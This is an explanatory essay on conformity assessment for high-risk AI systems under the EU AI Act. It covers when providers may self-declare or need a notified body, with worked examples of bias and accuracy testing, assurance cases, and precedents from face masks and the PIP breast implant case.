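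The legal basis for treating restrictions this way is weaker than the guidance suggests. Article 17 of the Radio Equipment Directive mentions standards that do not exist or that the manufacturer has not fully applied, but not restricted standards, and the guidance is not binding. The toy directive does mention restricted standards, and its wording is stricter because it makes no exception for a toy that avoids the restricted option. Bitkom sensibly advises manufacturers to check first whether a restriction concerns their product, then how it affects the presumption of conformity, and then whether they need a notified body.

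When the Commission issued its guidance, 24 notified bodies were competent to assess cybersecurity under the directive. That is few for a class of products that includes most things with an internet connection, which helps explain why the Commission was so anxious to have standards to cite. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/339* (2026) repeals the radio cybersecurity rules from 11 December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on the security of digital products, applies in full.

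### Biometric systems under the AI Act

The AI Act also contains both answers. It has a conditional rule for the biometric systems in point 1 of Annex III, which include systems that identify people at a distance, sort them into categories by bodily features, or infer their emotions. The 2026 amendments left this rule unchanged from the European Union's *Article 43 Conformity assessment* (2024).

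If the provider of a biometric system has applied harmonised standards or common specifications, it can choose between self-declaration and a notified body. It must use a notified body in four situations:

- no harmonised standards exist and no common specifications are available;
- the provider has not applied the standard, or has applied only part of it;
- common specifications exist but the provider has not applied them;
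- the Commission cited the standard with a restriction, in which case the duty covers only the restricted part.

The last of these is more precise than its counterparts in the toy and radio laws. If the Commission cited an accuracy standard but excluded a clause on testing in poor light, the provider would need a notified body only for that clause and could assess the rest itself.

The one standard cited so far, EN 18286, does not let providers self-declare because it covers quality management, which is in Section 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Article 43(1) refers to the requirements in Section 2, such as risk management, data and accuracy. If the obligations applied today, every provider of a new biometric system would need a notified body.

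The position may be less clear by 2 December 2027, when the obligations begin. On the present timetable, it is quite possible that the Commission will by then have cited standards on risk management and cybersecurity but none on accuracy. A provider could argue that it has applied all the harmonised standards there are, and an authority could answer that standards for accuracy "do not exist". The authority's reading seems better, because the rule is meant to bring in an outsider where a standard does not settle the matter. But unlike the rule on regulated products, Article 43(1) does not require the standards to cover all the requirements, which gives the provider's argument some support.

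Providers can normally choose their notified body, but the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body if police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions will use the system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also makes the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, responsible for third-party assessment of some systems, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission must entrust this work to notified bodies, and the provider pays.

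### Employment, education, credit and the rest of Annex III

Points 2 to 8 cover critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and emergency calls, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. For systems in these areas, providers "shall follow the conformity assessment procedure based on internal control", which does not involve a notified body. Article 43(2) attaches no condition about standards, so the provider of a recruitment program may self-declare whether or not the Commission has cited any.

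Recital 78 of the AI Act sets out one partial exception, for AI systems that also count as important or critical products under the Cyber Resilience Act. For cybersecurity only, these systems follow the Cyber Resilience Act's procedures, which can involve a notified body. Their providers still self-declare for accuracy, bias and the other AI requirements.

The leniency also gives the providers it covers less reason to prefer the standards committee's method to their own. A maker of face recognition systems that follows a complete set of cited standards avoids the cost and delay of a notified body, whereas a maker of recruitment software gains only the presumption of conformity, which is still useful if an authority objects.

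### AI inside regulated products

High-risk systems covered by a product law in Section A of Annex I, such as the laws on toys and medical devices, follow the assessment procedure in that law, with the AI requirements added. Medical device law requires a notified body to assess software that detects fractures, whatever standards its maker has applied. The difficult cases arise where the product law lets makers self-declare if they follow standards.

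Suppose a toy robot uses a high-risk camera system to stop its arm before it pinches a child's finger, and the maker has applied cited toy standards covering every relevant hazard. Under the new Article 43(3), the maker may self-declare only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications "covering all requirements" in Section 2 of the AI Act's chapter on high-risk systems. If these leave out even one requirement, such as accuracy, the maker cannot self-declare.

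This condition was already in the 2024 text. In 2026 the European Union added that classification as high-risk "does not affect the choice" of procedure open to manufacturers. If the product law doesn't require third-party assessment, they need not choose it only because the product contains a high-risk AI system. The additions can't mean that the toy maker may self-declare without any AI standards, because the condition just before them would then have no effect. Recital 20 points to a narrower meaning, under which the manufacturer may continue to rely on standards for both laws. Read alone, however, the additions support the broader meaning. A manufacturer facing a long wait for a notified body will be tempted by it, and a court may have to decide.

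Another amendment keeps the radio rules from making AI systems high-risk by accident. An AI safety component in a regulated product is high-risk only if the product has to undergo third-party assessment. Under the new Article 6(1c), a product does not meet that condition if it needs third-party assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety. This probably covers the payment terminal that must go to a notified body because of the security of its updates, since the risk there is fraud. That is not certain, because the article's only examples are radio spectrum and interference.

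Machinery is no longer under this system because the amendment moved the Machinery Regulation to Section B of Annex I. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act, shows that little of it still applies to Section B products. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until it cites AI standards or adopts common specifications under that regulation, the standards and specifications under the AI Act will give machinery makers a presumption of conformity. Whether a maker can self-declare depends on the machinery lists described above, so a safety component that keeps learning must go to a notified body even if every standard is in place.

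### Finding the route for a particular system

1. Check whether the AI system is itself a product under one of the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one. If it is neither, go to step 4.
2. If the law is in Section B, as machinery law now is, that law determines the procedure.
3. If the law is in Section A, see whether it requires third-party assessment because of risks to health or safety.
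   - If it always does, a notified body assesses the AI requirements too.
   - If it lets makers who follow cited standards self-declare, they may do so only if they have also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.
   - If it never does, the system is not high-risk on this ground. Go to step 4.
4. Check whether Annex III lists the system's use. If it does not, the AI Act requires no conformity assessment. The same holds if the provider documents, under Article 6(3), that the system poses no significant risk.
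5. If the use is in point 1 (biometrics), the provider may self-declare only where it has applied cited, unrestricted standards or common specifications. Elsewhere it needs a notified body.
6. If the use is in points 2 to 8, the provider self-declares, with or without standards.

A system that comes under both a Section A law and Annex III follows the product law, which is why the steps begin there.

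The launch date can matter more than any of this. Under the amended Article 111, systems already on the market when the obligations begin are exempt until the provider significantly changes their design. According to the European Union, one unit lawfully sold before that date exempts later units of the same type and model. A firm that starts selling a face recognition system in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it without a conformity assessment, while a competitor that launches in January 2028 may need a notified body. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Providers selling to the private market have a considerable incentive to launch early and avoid significant design changes.

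### Is the lenient rule justified?

Recital 125 gives the official reasons for the lenient rule. In it, the legislators accept that the complexity and risks of high-risk AI call for an adequate form of third-party assessment, but note that existing certifiers' experience is in product safety, where the risks are different. They therefore limited third-party assessment outside regulated products, "at least in an initial phase", with biometrics as the only exception.

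The argument from experience has some force. An engineer who has certified pressure vessels for twenty years has no special insight into whether a program treats older job applicants unfairly. The engineer's certificate could do harm if employers and applicants took it as proof of fairness. A shortage of assessors would also delay every new product, which would most hurt small firms that cannot wait a year for revenue.

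But experience depends partly on demand. Laboratories invested in radio cybersecurity because they expected a new law to bring them customers, and some were ready before the standards existed. They will not make a comparable investment in recruitment or credit scoring while the law never requires providers to use them. Lack of experience is therefore a good reason to introduce third-party assessment gradually, but not to exempt providers permanently.

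The biometric exception is also hard to reconcile with the official reasons. Laboratories have measured the error rates of face recognition for more than twenty years, so assessors have measurements to draw on. But emotion recognition is in the same point of Annex III, and psychologists dispute whether faces reliably reveal emotions. If inexperience and unfamiliar risks justify letting makers assess their own recruitment programs, they would seem to justify the same for emotion recognition. Legislators more likely made the exception because they found biometric surveillance especially alarming.

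The main objection is that the requirements hardest to measure get the least outside scrutiny. A notified body examines the fracture program, whose missed fractures anyone can count, but no outsider examines the recruitment program before launch, although its accuracy and bias are much harder to measure. Its provider chooses the measures and the pass mark, and earns money only if the product passes.

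An outside assessor can review a provider's choices even when no validated test exists. The assessor can notice that a firm tried four measures of bias and reported the most flattering one, or that its "qualified" label came from the decisions of a biased manager. Such a review is more useful when there is no validated test, because much more depends on the provider's choices and others have no test they can repeat later to expose a false claim. Defenders of the rule can rightly reply that an outsider cannot measure what nobody knows how to measure, and the payment terminal example shows that a notified body may have no agreed criterion either. On balance the objection seems right, but it supports reviewing the provider's reasoning more than it supports certifying that the system is fair.

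This does not make the biometric rule a good model. That rule lifts the duty to use a notified body once the provider applies the right standards, on the assumption that those standards supply what was missing. If they prescribe a process and leave the thresholds to the provider, as the risk-management draft does, a biometric provider could avoid outside scrutiny while setting its own pass mark. The Commission could prevent this by citing the standards with a restriction, as it did for software updates in financial equipment, where it found the standard's criteria too weak. Under Article 43(1), such a restriction would keep the notified body involved for the restricted part.

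For systems in points 2 to 8, Article 43(6) allows the Commission to require third-party assessment by delegated act, without a new law, unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission can impose all or part of the notified-body procedure. For example, it could require outside review of the technical documentation for recruitment programs and leave the rules for other uses unchanged. It must consider how well self-declaration has prevented or minimised risks, and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

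The Commission will find it hard to apply the first of these criteria. If no test can detect unfair rejections, self-declaration may look effective because the failures go undetected. Evidence would have to come from complaints, court cases and investigations, which take years. The obligations begin in December 2027, and the Commission must report on its use of delegated powers by about November 2028, nine months before the first five-year term of those powers ends. It will have less than a year of experience by then. The term renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, so the Commission can wait for better evidence. These providers will continue to assess themselves until it acts.

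## How does a provider assess itself without a standard?

If the obligations began today, the provider of a recruitment program would have to assess it alone, with a cited standard for quality management but for nothing else. The procedure consists of three checks, according to the copy of *Annex VI* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the program meets the essential requirements. Finally, it verifies that its development process and its plan for monitoring the program after launch are consistent with that documentation.

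The duty to test comes from Article 9, not Annex VI, and the test results enter the assessment through the file. The missing standard matters most in the second check, where the provider must decide whether its own evidence is good enough. Annex VI lets the person who wrote the file also examine it. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards could assign adversarial testing to a team independent of the developers, and a careful firm would also have someone independent examine the file.

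### Requirements, hazards and substitutes

The provider first lists the requirements the program must satisfy: risk management, data, documentation, logs, instructions for use, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It then notes what would count as evidence for each. Showing that the program keeps logs provides most of the evidence needed for that requirement, but the provider has to find or invent a method for assessing bias.

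The provider next has to analyse the system's risks, including those from foreseeable misuse. An employer may use a program built for office jobs to screen drivers, or read only the first ten names on a ranking, which in effect rejects everyone below them. Applicants may hide text in their CVs to raise their scores. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (Forster, Autischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a less obvious hazard. A chatbot that interviews applicants and lists their skills may credit confident people with more skills than equally competent people who are cautious or writing in a second language.

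Bisconti and Galisai want providers to trace each hazard to a control, and each control to a test. If a provider does this in a table, an untested hazard shows up as an empty cell.

Where no cited standard exists, the provider looks for a substitute. Bitkom lists European standards that the Commission has not cited, international and national standards, the specifications of an industry or a single company, and the manufacturer's own solutions, which may borrow from standards for similar products. All of these exist for AI in some form:

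- **European drafts.** The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas in which it has requested standards, including conformity assessment itself. A draft such as prEN 18283 on bias is probably the best guide to what the Commission will later cite, but its text can still change. CEN and CENELEC also have a 2024 technical report on assessing AI, which identifies gaps in existing schemes, according to iTeh's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*.
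- **International documents.** ISO/IEC TS 4213 covers the measurement of classification performance, and ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 the testing of AI-based systems. The second calls on developers to justify their metrics by the risks of the model, as Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) note in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, but existing standards do not prescribe which metric suits which use.
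- **Sector and national methods.** Banks can reuse the way they validate credit models. Spain's AI supervisor has published a guide to the whole procedure, AESIA's *Conformity assessment guideline*.
- **The provider's own method.** This is likely to be necessary for at least part of the bias requirement.

None of these substitutes gives the provider a presumption of conformity, and the AI Act does not rank them. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, which many firms advertise, covers only how an organisation manages AI.

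For ordinary products, Bitkom mentions voluntary assessment by a notified body, but only where absolutely necessary, given the cost and delay. The provider of a recruitment program does not have this option under the AI Act. A notified body may assess only the kinds of system a member state has designated it for, and the EU's list of kinds includes no Annex III systems except biometric ones. The provider can still pay a laboratory to repeat its tests.

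### Justifying a home-made test

Suppose the provider suspects that its program favours men. Forster and colleagues propose a test for interview transcripts that also works for CVs. The tester replaces the words that reveal a person's sex with their counterparts and checks whether the result changes. The provider makes a male and a female version of each of 1,000 CVs and compares the program's shortlisting decisions. The provider's justification might look like this, with invented figures.

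| Part of the justification | What the provider writes |
|---|---|
| Property claimed | Shortlisting does not depend on words that reveal an applicant's sex |
| Why the test measures it | The two versions differ only in those words, so any difference beyond random variation comes from them |
| Test population | 1,000 CVs from applicants for office jobs in Germany, none used in training |
| Result and error | The two versions got different decisions in 30 cases, or 3% (95% confidence interval about 2% to 4%); the male version won in 24 and the female version in 6 |
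| Repeatability | When the provider ran identical CVs twice, 10 decisions in 1,000 changed |
| Pass mark and reason | One sex may win at most 6 more cases than the other, because random variation rarely produces a larger difference |
| Not tested | Career breaks, part-time work and other indirect signs of sex; other jobs; CVs in other languages |

The program fails, with a difference of 18. A provider that reported only that 97% of decisions stayed the same would have hidden this. Some of the 30 changed decisions are probably random, since even identical CVs produce 10. But random changes would favour men and women about equally often, and a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 would arise by chance only about once in 700 tests.

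The reason for the pass mark is also weaker than it looks, because it explains why the provider cannot reliably detect a smaller difference with 1,000 CVs but not why applicants should tolerate one. To defend the figure properly, the provider would have to discuss how much losing a place on the shortlist harms an applicant and how much it would cost the firm to reduce the difference further.

If the provider corrected the program and it passed, the result would support only the narrow claim in the first row, that the program does not react to gendered words. The provider could not fairly say that the program does not discriminate, because it could still mark applicants down for career breaks, which women take more often than men.

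Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices that a provider must make, and should document, when assessing accuracy: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them, and where to set the threshold. Their example is software that detects melanoma in photographs of moles. Such software would normally go to a notified body, but a provider that assesses itself faces the same choices. If 2 people in 1,000 have melanoma, software that never finds any is right 99.8% of the time. The provider therefore needs to know what share of melanomas the software finds and what share of its alarms are correct. Combining the two into a single score hides which kind of error the software makes, so Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues favour reporting them separately.

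If several photographs show the same patient, the provider may do better to divide the data into training and test sets by patient rather than by photograph, because the software will have to work on new patients. The provider can estimate the error in the test score by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new test sets at random from the existing one and recording how much the score varies. Bootstrapping cannot correct for people who are missing from the data.

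Human performance is an obvious pass mark, but the provider must still choose between the average dermatologist and the best one. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the software's role. Software that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups should outperform dermatologists, but a lower level may be enough for software that only supplements visits to a general practitioner.

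### Trials with real people

Tests on stored data can't show how employers will use a ranking. A provider can find out in a regulatory sandbox, where it develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision before launch. Under the 2026 amendments, every member state must have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027, only four months before the obligations for recruitment programs begin. The provider and the authority agree on a plan, which can include tests on real people. The AI Office may open its own sandbox for the systems it supervises, with priority for smaller firms.

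A provider can also run a trial outside a sandbox. Article 60 originally allowed this only for Annex III systems, but the European Union has extended it to AI covered by the product laws in Section A of Annex I. For Section B products such as machinery, each member state may decide whether to allow trials. Under Article 60, the provider submits a plan to the market surveillance authority for approval, and participants normally must give informed consent. It must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A trial can last six months, with one extension of up to six more.

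For recruitment, such a trial could supply evidence that an employer's past data cannot. The employer could interview a random sample of the applicants whom the program would have rejected, without telling the interviewers which ones they were. If the interviewers wanted to hire many of them, the program would be rejecting good applicants. The evidence would still be limited, because a few months is too short to learn much about how people perform in a job, and applicants who expect the program to treat them badly may refuse to take part.

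At the end of a sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, their results and what the participants learned. Article 57 lets providers use the report to demonstrate compliance, and market surveillance authorities and notified bodies must take it "positively into account". The report is therefore useful evidence that the tests took place as described and that the provider did not suppress the results. But it does not create a presumption of conformity, and it covers only the version tested, which the provider may have retrained since. Supervision also does not validate a test, because an official who watches the provider compute a bias score cannot tell from that whether the score tracks discrimination.

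### Combining imperfect evidence

By now the provider may have several pieces of evidence, none of them conclusive. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power often combine such evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that breaks a claim into narrower claims and supports each with evidence. Bisconti and Galisai recommend assurance cases for AI. They say the provider should state the remaining risk and update the case whenever it retrains the model, changes the data or finds that the conditions of use have shifted.

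The main claim for the recruitment program might be that an applicant's sex makes no material difference to shortlisting for office jobs in Germany. The provider could support this claim with the word-swapping test, the interviews from the trial, and error rates for men and women based on the judgment of recruiters who saw no names. The recruiters' judgments cover career breaks, which the word-swapping test leaves out, and the trial covers what employers do with the ranking.

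Several weak pieces of evidence can make a fairly strong case if they are weak for different reasons. If the recruiters and the interviewers share a prejudice against people who have worked part-time, their results will agree but both be wrong. To make a good case, a provider therefore has to explain why its pieces of evidence are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason.

The weakness of an assurance case is that its author also chooses the evidence. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all fourteen people on board died. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise, because the people who prepared it assumed from the start that an aircraft with decades of service was safe. This can happen without dishonesty, since people who set out to support a conclusion tend to stop looking once they have enough evidence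 for it.

A provider can reduce this problem by fixing its list of tests in advance, reporting all of them, and asking someone outside the project to argue the opposite case. Bisconti and Galisai also propose that the provider state which functions and interactions it has not yet tested, and package its test environment so that others can repeat its tests. The second measure seems more valuable, because others can check the results without relying on the provider to be honest. Neither measure ensures that anyone challenges the provider's assessment before launch.

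### The file and the signature

The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation, beginning with the system's intended purpose and version. For testing, the provider must describe its test data and metrics, explain why the metrics are appropriate, report accuracy for the specific groups on which it intends the system to be used, and include test reports dated and signed by the responsible people.

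Under point 7, a provider that has applied cited standards lists them. One that has applied none must give "a detailed description of the solutions adopted" to meet the requirements, and list any other standards and specifications it used. This is where the provider justifies the word-swapping test and explains why it chose that test over the alternatives. A sentence such as "we tested for bias using industry best practice" would not be detailed enough.

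Smaller firms may use a simplified form, which the Commission has to provide and notified bodies must accept. The form shortens the paperwork but does not lower the requirement, because the file must still "demonstrate" compliance. The file also contains a plan for monitoring the system after launch. The Commission's guidance on that plan, with a template, is due by 2 September 2027, so a provider that waits for it will have three months left.

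If the three checks succeed, the provider signs the EU declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and, for most Annex III uses, registers the system in an EU database. It must keep the file and the declaration for ten years. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. By signing, the provider declares that the system meets the requirements, not just that it passed the provider's tests, so the file must justify treating those test results as evidence that the requirements are met.

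### A trial run with emotion recognition

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) did much of this work on a real system in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The system, RIOT, is an art installation in which a webcam films the visitor's face and the on-screen story changes with the emotion the software detects. They assessed the software with the AI Assessment Catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue works like a detailed questionnaire and covers six dimensions of trustworthiness. They examined two of these, reliability and fairness. They had rated other dimensions as equally risky but lacked the time to assess them.

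Since the original software was no longer in development, they rebuilt it as a baseline. The baseline picked the right emotion out of four in 53.88% of images, where guessing would give 25%. Further tests showed that its average confidence in its answers was only about 27%, so it rated the four emotions as almost equally likely. The accuracy figure in the earlier documentation did not show this. The images also had no labels for age, sex or race, so they could not test for fairness.

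They then built a much larger model, added a third collection of faces, and labelled the images by sex, race and age.

| | Baseline | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Average confidence | about 27% | 78.7% |
| Accuracy for women / men | not measurable | 69.78% / 66.22% |
| Accuracy for Caucasian / Asian / African-American faces | not measurable | nearly 70% / 67% / 62% |
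| Accuracy for people aged 70 and over | not measurable | 45.61% |

The pass mark for accuracy was 60%, and Autischer and colleagues concluded that the improved model satisfied the catalogue on both dimensions. Their most useful finding is that the questions led them to run tests they would otherwise have skipped, which exposed faults they could then correct.

The study has gaps as a justification of the kind Annex IV calls for. Autischer and colleagues give no reason for the 60%, and they call the differences between races acceptable without stating a limit. Results for people over 70 fall well below the pass mark. They did not fix this because they found no more images of older people, who are not the installation's main audience, and they say that other uses would require a solution first. That is defensible if the instructions for use state the limitation, but it shows how much a provider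 can excuse by defining the intended purpose narrowly. They created the demographic labels with another program, FairFace, so its mistakes affect the fairness results. The two accuracy figures come from different sets of images, so some of the improvement may be due to easier images.

The rise in confidence is also not clearly an improvement. A model that is right 68% of the time should be about 68% confident on average. If the 78.7% is an average over all the test images, the improved model went from underconfident to overconfident. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards could require calibration curves, which compare a model's confidence with how often it is right. Such a curve would have shown whether the improved model was overconfident.

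Autischer and colleagues give two reasons why their result does not amount to conformity with the AI Act. The first is that the harmonised standards are incomplete, so no presumption of conformity is available. The second is that the catalogue is neither a harmonised standard nor the procedure that leads to an EU declaration of conformity. The second reason is sound, but the first is not enough on its own, because standards are voluntary. The provider of a recruitment program could use the catalogue, describe it in its technical documentation as part of the solution adopted, and then carry out the procedure in Annex VI.

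Under the rules that apply from December 2027, and with the standards cited so far, a provider could not lawfully self-certify the emotion recognition software, however good its tests were. Autischer and colleagues place the software in point 1(c) of Annex III, among the biometric systems, and *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) confirms that these systems need a notified body while standards are missing. The study of this software is therefore better evidence of what self-assessment involves than of what its provider could do.

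### How reliable is self-declaration?

The Weizenbaum Institute's *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* warns that internal assessment reduces administrative burdens but may weaken oversight. Most ordinary products are also self-declared, and market surveillance authorities run campaigns in which they collect products, test them and report how many fail. These failure rates are weaker evidence about self-declaration than they appear.

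Authorities have small budgets and want to find dangerous goods, so they often test products that look suspicious. Suppose 1,000 models of kettle are on sale. A hundred of them have warning signs, such as a very low price or no manufacturer's address, and 40 of those are unsafe. Of the other 900, 18 are unsafe. An authority that tests 50 of the suspicious models will find about 20 unsafe ones and report a failure rate of 40%, although the rate for all 1,000 models is 5.8%. To estimate the general rate, the authority would need to sample at random from the whole market, or test both groups and weight each group's results by its share of the market.

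The failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. Some campaigns count a missing address or an incomplete declaration, which breaches the law but doesn't make the product unsafe. Even a high failure rate in a random sample would not show that self-declaration was to blame. To show that, the authority would need to compare it with the failure rate of similar products that a notified body had examined before sale.

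Applying such figures to AI is even harder, because a campaign needs a test. An inspector can measure a kettle's leakage current whatever its maker has declared. But to check a recruitment program for discrimination, the inspector would have to repeat the provider's own test or choose another that nobody has validated either. A campaign could therefore count incomplete files but would struggle to establish how many programs are unfair.

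## What can a notified body do when it has no test to apply?

Some providers are not allowed to assess their own systems. Suppose a firm sells software that infers from customer service callers' voices whether they are angry. This is emotion recognition, so the firm needs a notified body for as long as the relevant standards are missing. The firm has to hire the body because there is no standard for accuracy, so the body must assess accuracy without one.

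### From application to certificate

Annex VII of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's marked-up version, sets out what the notified body may do. The firm seeking assessment applies twice, once for its quality management system and once for the software's technical documentation. With each application, it declares in writing that it has not lodged the same one with another notified body.

The notified body decides whether the quality management system satisfies Article 17 and gives reasons for its decision. It does have a criterion for this part of the assessment, because the Commission has cited the standard EN 18286.

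Next the body examines the file. Where its task requires it, the body gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, through a remote connection if necessary. This could be the most revealing step for the anger software. Suppose the firm reports that the software recognises 90% of angry callers, but the body finds that the recordings come from actors told to sound angry, and that most of the actors appear in both the training and test data. The body can then see, without a validated test of anger, that the 90% figure is weak evidence of how well the software works on real callers.

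The body may then demand further evidence or tests. If it is still not satisfied with the provider's tests, it "shall itself directly carry out adequate tests, as appropriate". This is a duty, although "as appropriate" softens it. In this invented case, the body obtains 1,000 real calls, has three people listen to each, and counts a call as angry if at least two of them think so. They find 200 angry calls. The software flags 124 of these, or 62% (95% confidence interval about 55% to 69%), which is well below the firm's figure.

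Once the body has exhausted all other reasonable means of verifying conformity, it can obtain the trained model, including its parameters, by making a reasoned request. Laws on intellectual property and trade secrets still apply. The parameters may be of limited help, since inspecting them alone rarely reveals what a large network responds to. But a body that holds the model can run as many tests as it likes without the provider knowing which ones.

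If the system conforms, the body must issue a certificate and can attach conditions to it. If the system does not, the body must refuse and give detailed reasons. A provider whose training data fell short has to retrain the system before applying again. A certificate lasts at most four years for an Annex III system and five for an Annex I product. During that time, the provider must report any planned change that could affect compliance, and the body carries out periodic audits, in which it may test the system again. The body can suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate, and the provider must have a way to appeal.

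Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, think audits of the organisation are essential. They argue that an assessor cannot reach a conclusive result by inspecting a learning or opaque system once, so it matters how the provider handles later changes and surprises. This is a good argument for systems that get worse over time, but it is less persuasive where the difficulty is the test itself, because a well-organised firm can repeat an invalid test every month and document the results correctly.

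They also found that the procedures for many Annex I products involved no audit of the quality system, and that the Commission's proposed amendment would have let some bodies audit the organisation without examining the AI system. The legislators avoided both problems in the final text, which requires an assessment of the quality system and keeps the powers over data, further tests and model access. The body that assesses fracture software therefore has these powers.

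### Where judgement comes in

Annex VII does not define an "adequate" test. In the example, the body measured anger by listeners' opinions. This is reasonable, but listeners can mistake a loud caller for an angry one, and software trained on their opinions would make the same mistake and still score well. Another body might insist on asking callers afterwards how they felt. Some psychologists would object to both methods because they doubt that a voice reveals anger reliably enough to be worth measuring.

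The body also has to decide when it has enough evidence. It could ask for results by age, by accent, for bad phone lines and for people with speech disorders, but each request costs the provider money. Under Article 34, the body must avoid unnecessary burdens and consider the provider's size, but it must also respect the rigour that the Act requires.

Article 9 also requires the provider to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Suppose that the software also flags 80 of the 800 calls that the listeners did not consider angry. Those 80 make up 39% of the 204 calls it flags. Such errors harm hardly anyone if the call centre uses the flag only to pass callers to a more experienced employee. But if it uses the flag to end calls, about two in five of the people it cuts off have done nothing to deserve it. The body cannot determine by measurement whether 39% is acceptable, but it could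 reasonably certify the software for the first use if the provider's instructions exclude the second.

Annex VII allows only two outcomes, conformity and non-conformity, and gives the body no way to record that it cannot tell. The better reading is that the body should refuse certification if doubt remains, because Article 11 requires the technical documentation to "demonstrate" compliance and inconclusive evidence does not do so. In practice, the body and the provider will probably negotiate. The provider can replace its claim that the software detects anger with the claim that it predicts how listeners would describe a voice, which the body can check. The new claim is more honest, although customers may keep buying the product as an anger detector.

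### Expert panels for diagnostic tests

EU law on diagnostic tests gives the notified body some help in this situation. Regulation 2017/746 puts the highest-risk tests, such as those that screen donated blood for HIV, in class D. The Commission has set numerical requirements for many of these tests in common specifications. Where it has not, and the test is the first of its type to be certified, the notified body must send the manufacturer's performance evaluation report to a panel of independent experts.

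The report must cover three things that people often confuse. Scientific validity is the link between the substance measured and the disease. Analytical performance is how well the device detects that substance. Clinical performance is how well its results match the condition of actual patients. A device can detect an antibody flawlessly and still be useless if the antibody is only weakly linked to the disease.

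The same division would help with the anger software. Its provider would have to show that features such as pitch and loudness are connected with anger, that the software measures them correctly over a telephone line, and that it gives the right answer for real callers. The firm's 90% figure was not adequate evidence for any of these. The AI Act requires appropriate metrics and an explanation of why they are appropriate, but it does not separately require evidence of scientific validity. A notified body could still request that evidence under its power to demand more.

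The notified body must give the panel's views due consideration, but it still makes the decision. But where the Commission has designated an EU reference laboratory for that kind of test, the laboratory tests the device itself, and the notified body may not issue a certificate if the laboratory's opinion is unfavourable.

A panel can tell the notified body that the manufacturer chose too few samples or the wrong patients, which a non-specialist may miss, but it cannot supply knowledge that its field lacks. The Commission also publishes the panel's views so that other manufacturers and notified bodies can learn from them. This matters because only the first device of a type goes to the panel.

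Notified bodies under the AI Act have no such panel to consult. The scientific panel created by the Act advises the AI Office and national authorities, mainly on general-purpose models. A similar procedure for the first emotion recognition system of each type would cost little, since there are unlikely to be many types. It would also let people qualified to judge the dispute among psychologists do so.

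### The face mask protocol of 2020

In March 2020, hospitals across Europe were running out of protective masks, and notified bodies could not test new ones fast enough. In Recommendation 2020/403, the Commission told notified bodies to give such equipment priority. It also said they could accept technical solutions other than the harmonised standards, such as those based on World Health Organization advice, if these gave adequate protection. A body that issued a certificate on this basis was to inform the other notified bodies and the authority that had designated it.

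Notified bodies for protective equipment already had a coordination group, which writes "recommendations for use", short, non-binding agreed answers to technical questions. The group used one to set out a shorter test programme for masks meant to protect against the coronavirus. The programme kept core measurements from EN 149, the existing standard, such as how much fine aerosol passes through the filter and how hard it is to breathe through the mask, but left out tests for hazards found mainly in industry. The certificates covered protection against the virus only, so a builder could not rely on such a mask against dust. In September 2021, when supplies had recovered, the Commission issued a new recommendation that phased out the special arrangements.

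This improvisation was sensible. The bodies agreed on one protocol, so a manufacturer gained little by looking for a body with easier tests. They also narrowed the claim to fit the tests, so nobody certified more than the laboratories had measured.

This is a weaker precedent for AI than it first appears. The bodies already had a validated test for filtration and shortened it, so they knew what they were giving up. For the anger software, they would have to agree on a first method. If they agreed on a poor one, they would all make the same mistake, and their consensus would give it more authority.

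Article 38 of the AI Act requires the Commission to set up a similar group for notified bodies that assess high-risk AI systems. National authorities must make sure the bodies they notify take part, directly or through representatives. The group could write recommendations for use. These would give providers no presumption of conformity, but providers would at least know in advance what an assessor was likely to ask for.

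Article 46 of the Act sets a separate rule for emergencies. A market surveillance authority can temporarily allow a particular system onto its national market before the assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. The authority still has to conclude that the system meets the essential requirements, so it must also judge compliance without a validated test, and in less time than a notified body would have.

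### Breast implants and the duty to look

A notified body with wide powers may choose not to use them. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. For years it filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel described in its file. The notified body TÜV Rheinland had approved the company's quality system and made eight announced visits to the factory between 1998 and 2008. It did not examine the implants or check the company's business records, which would have shown what silicone PIP was buying. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010.

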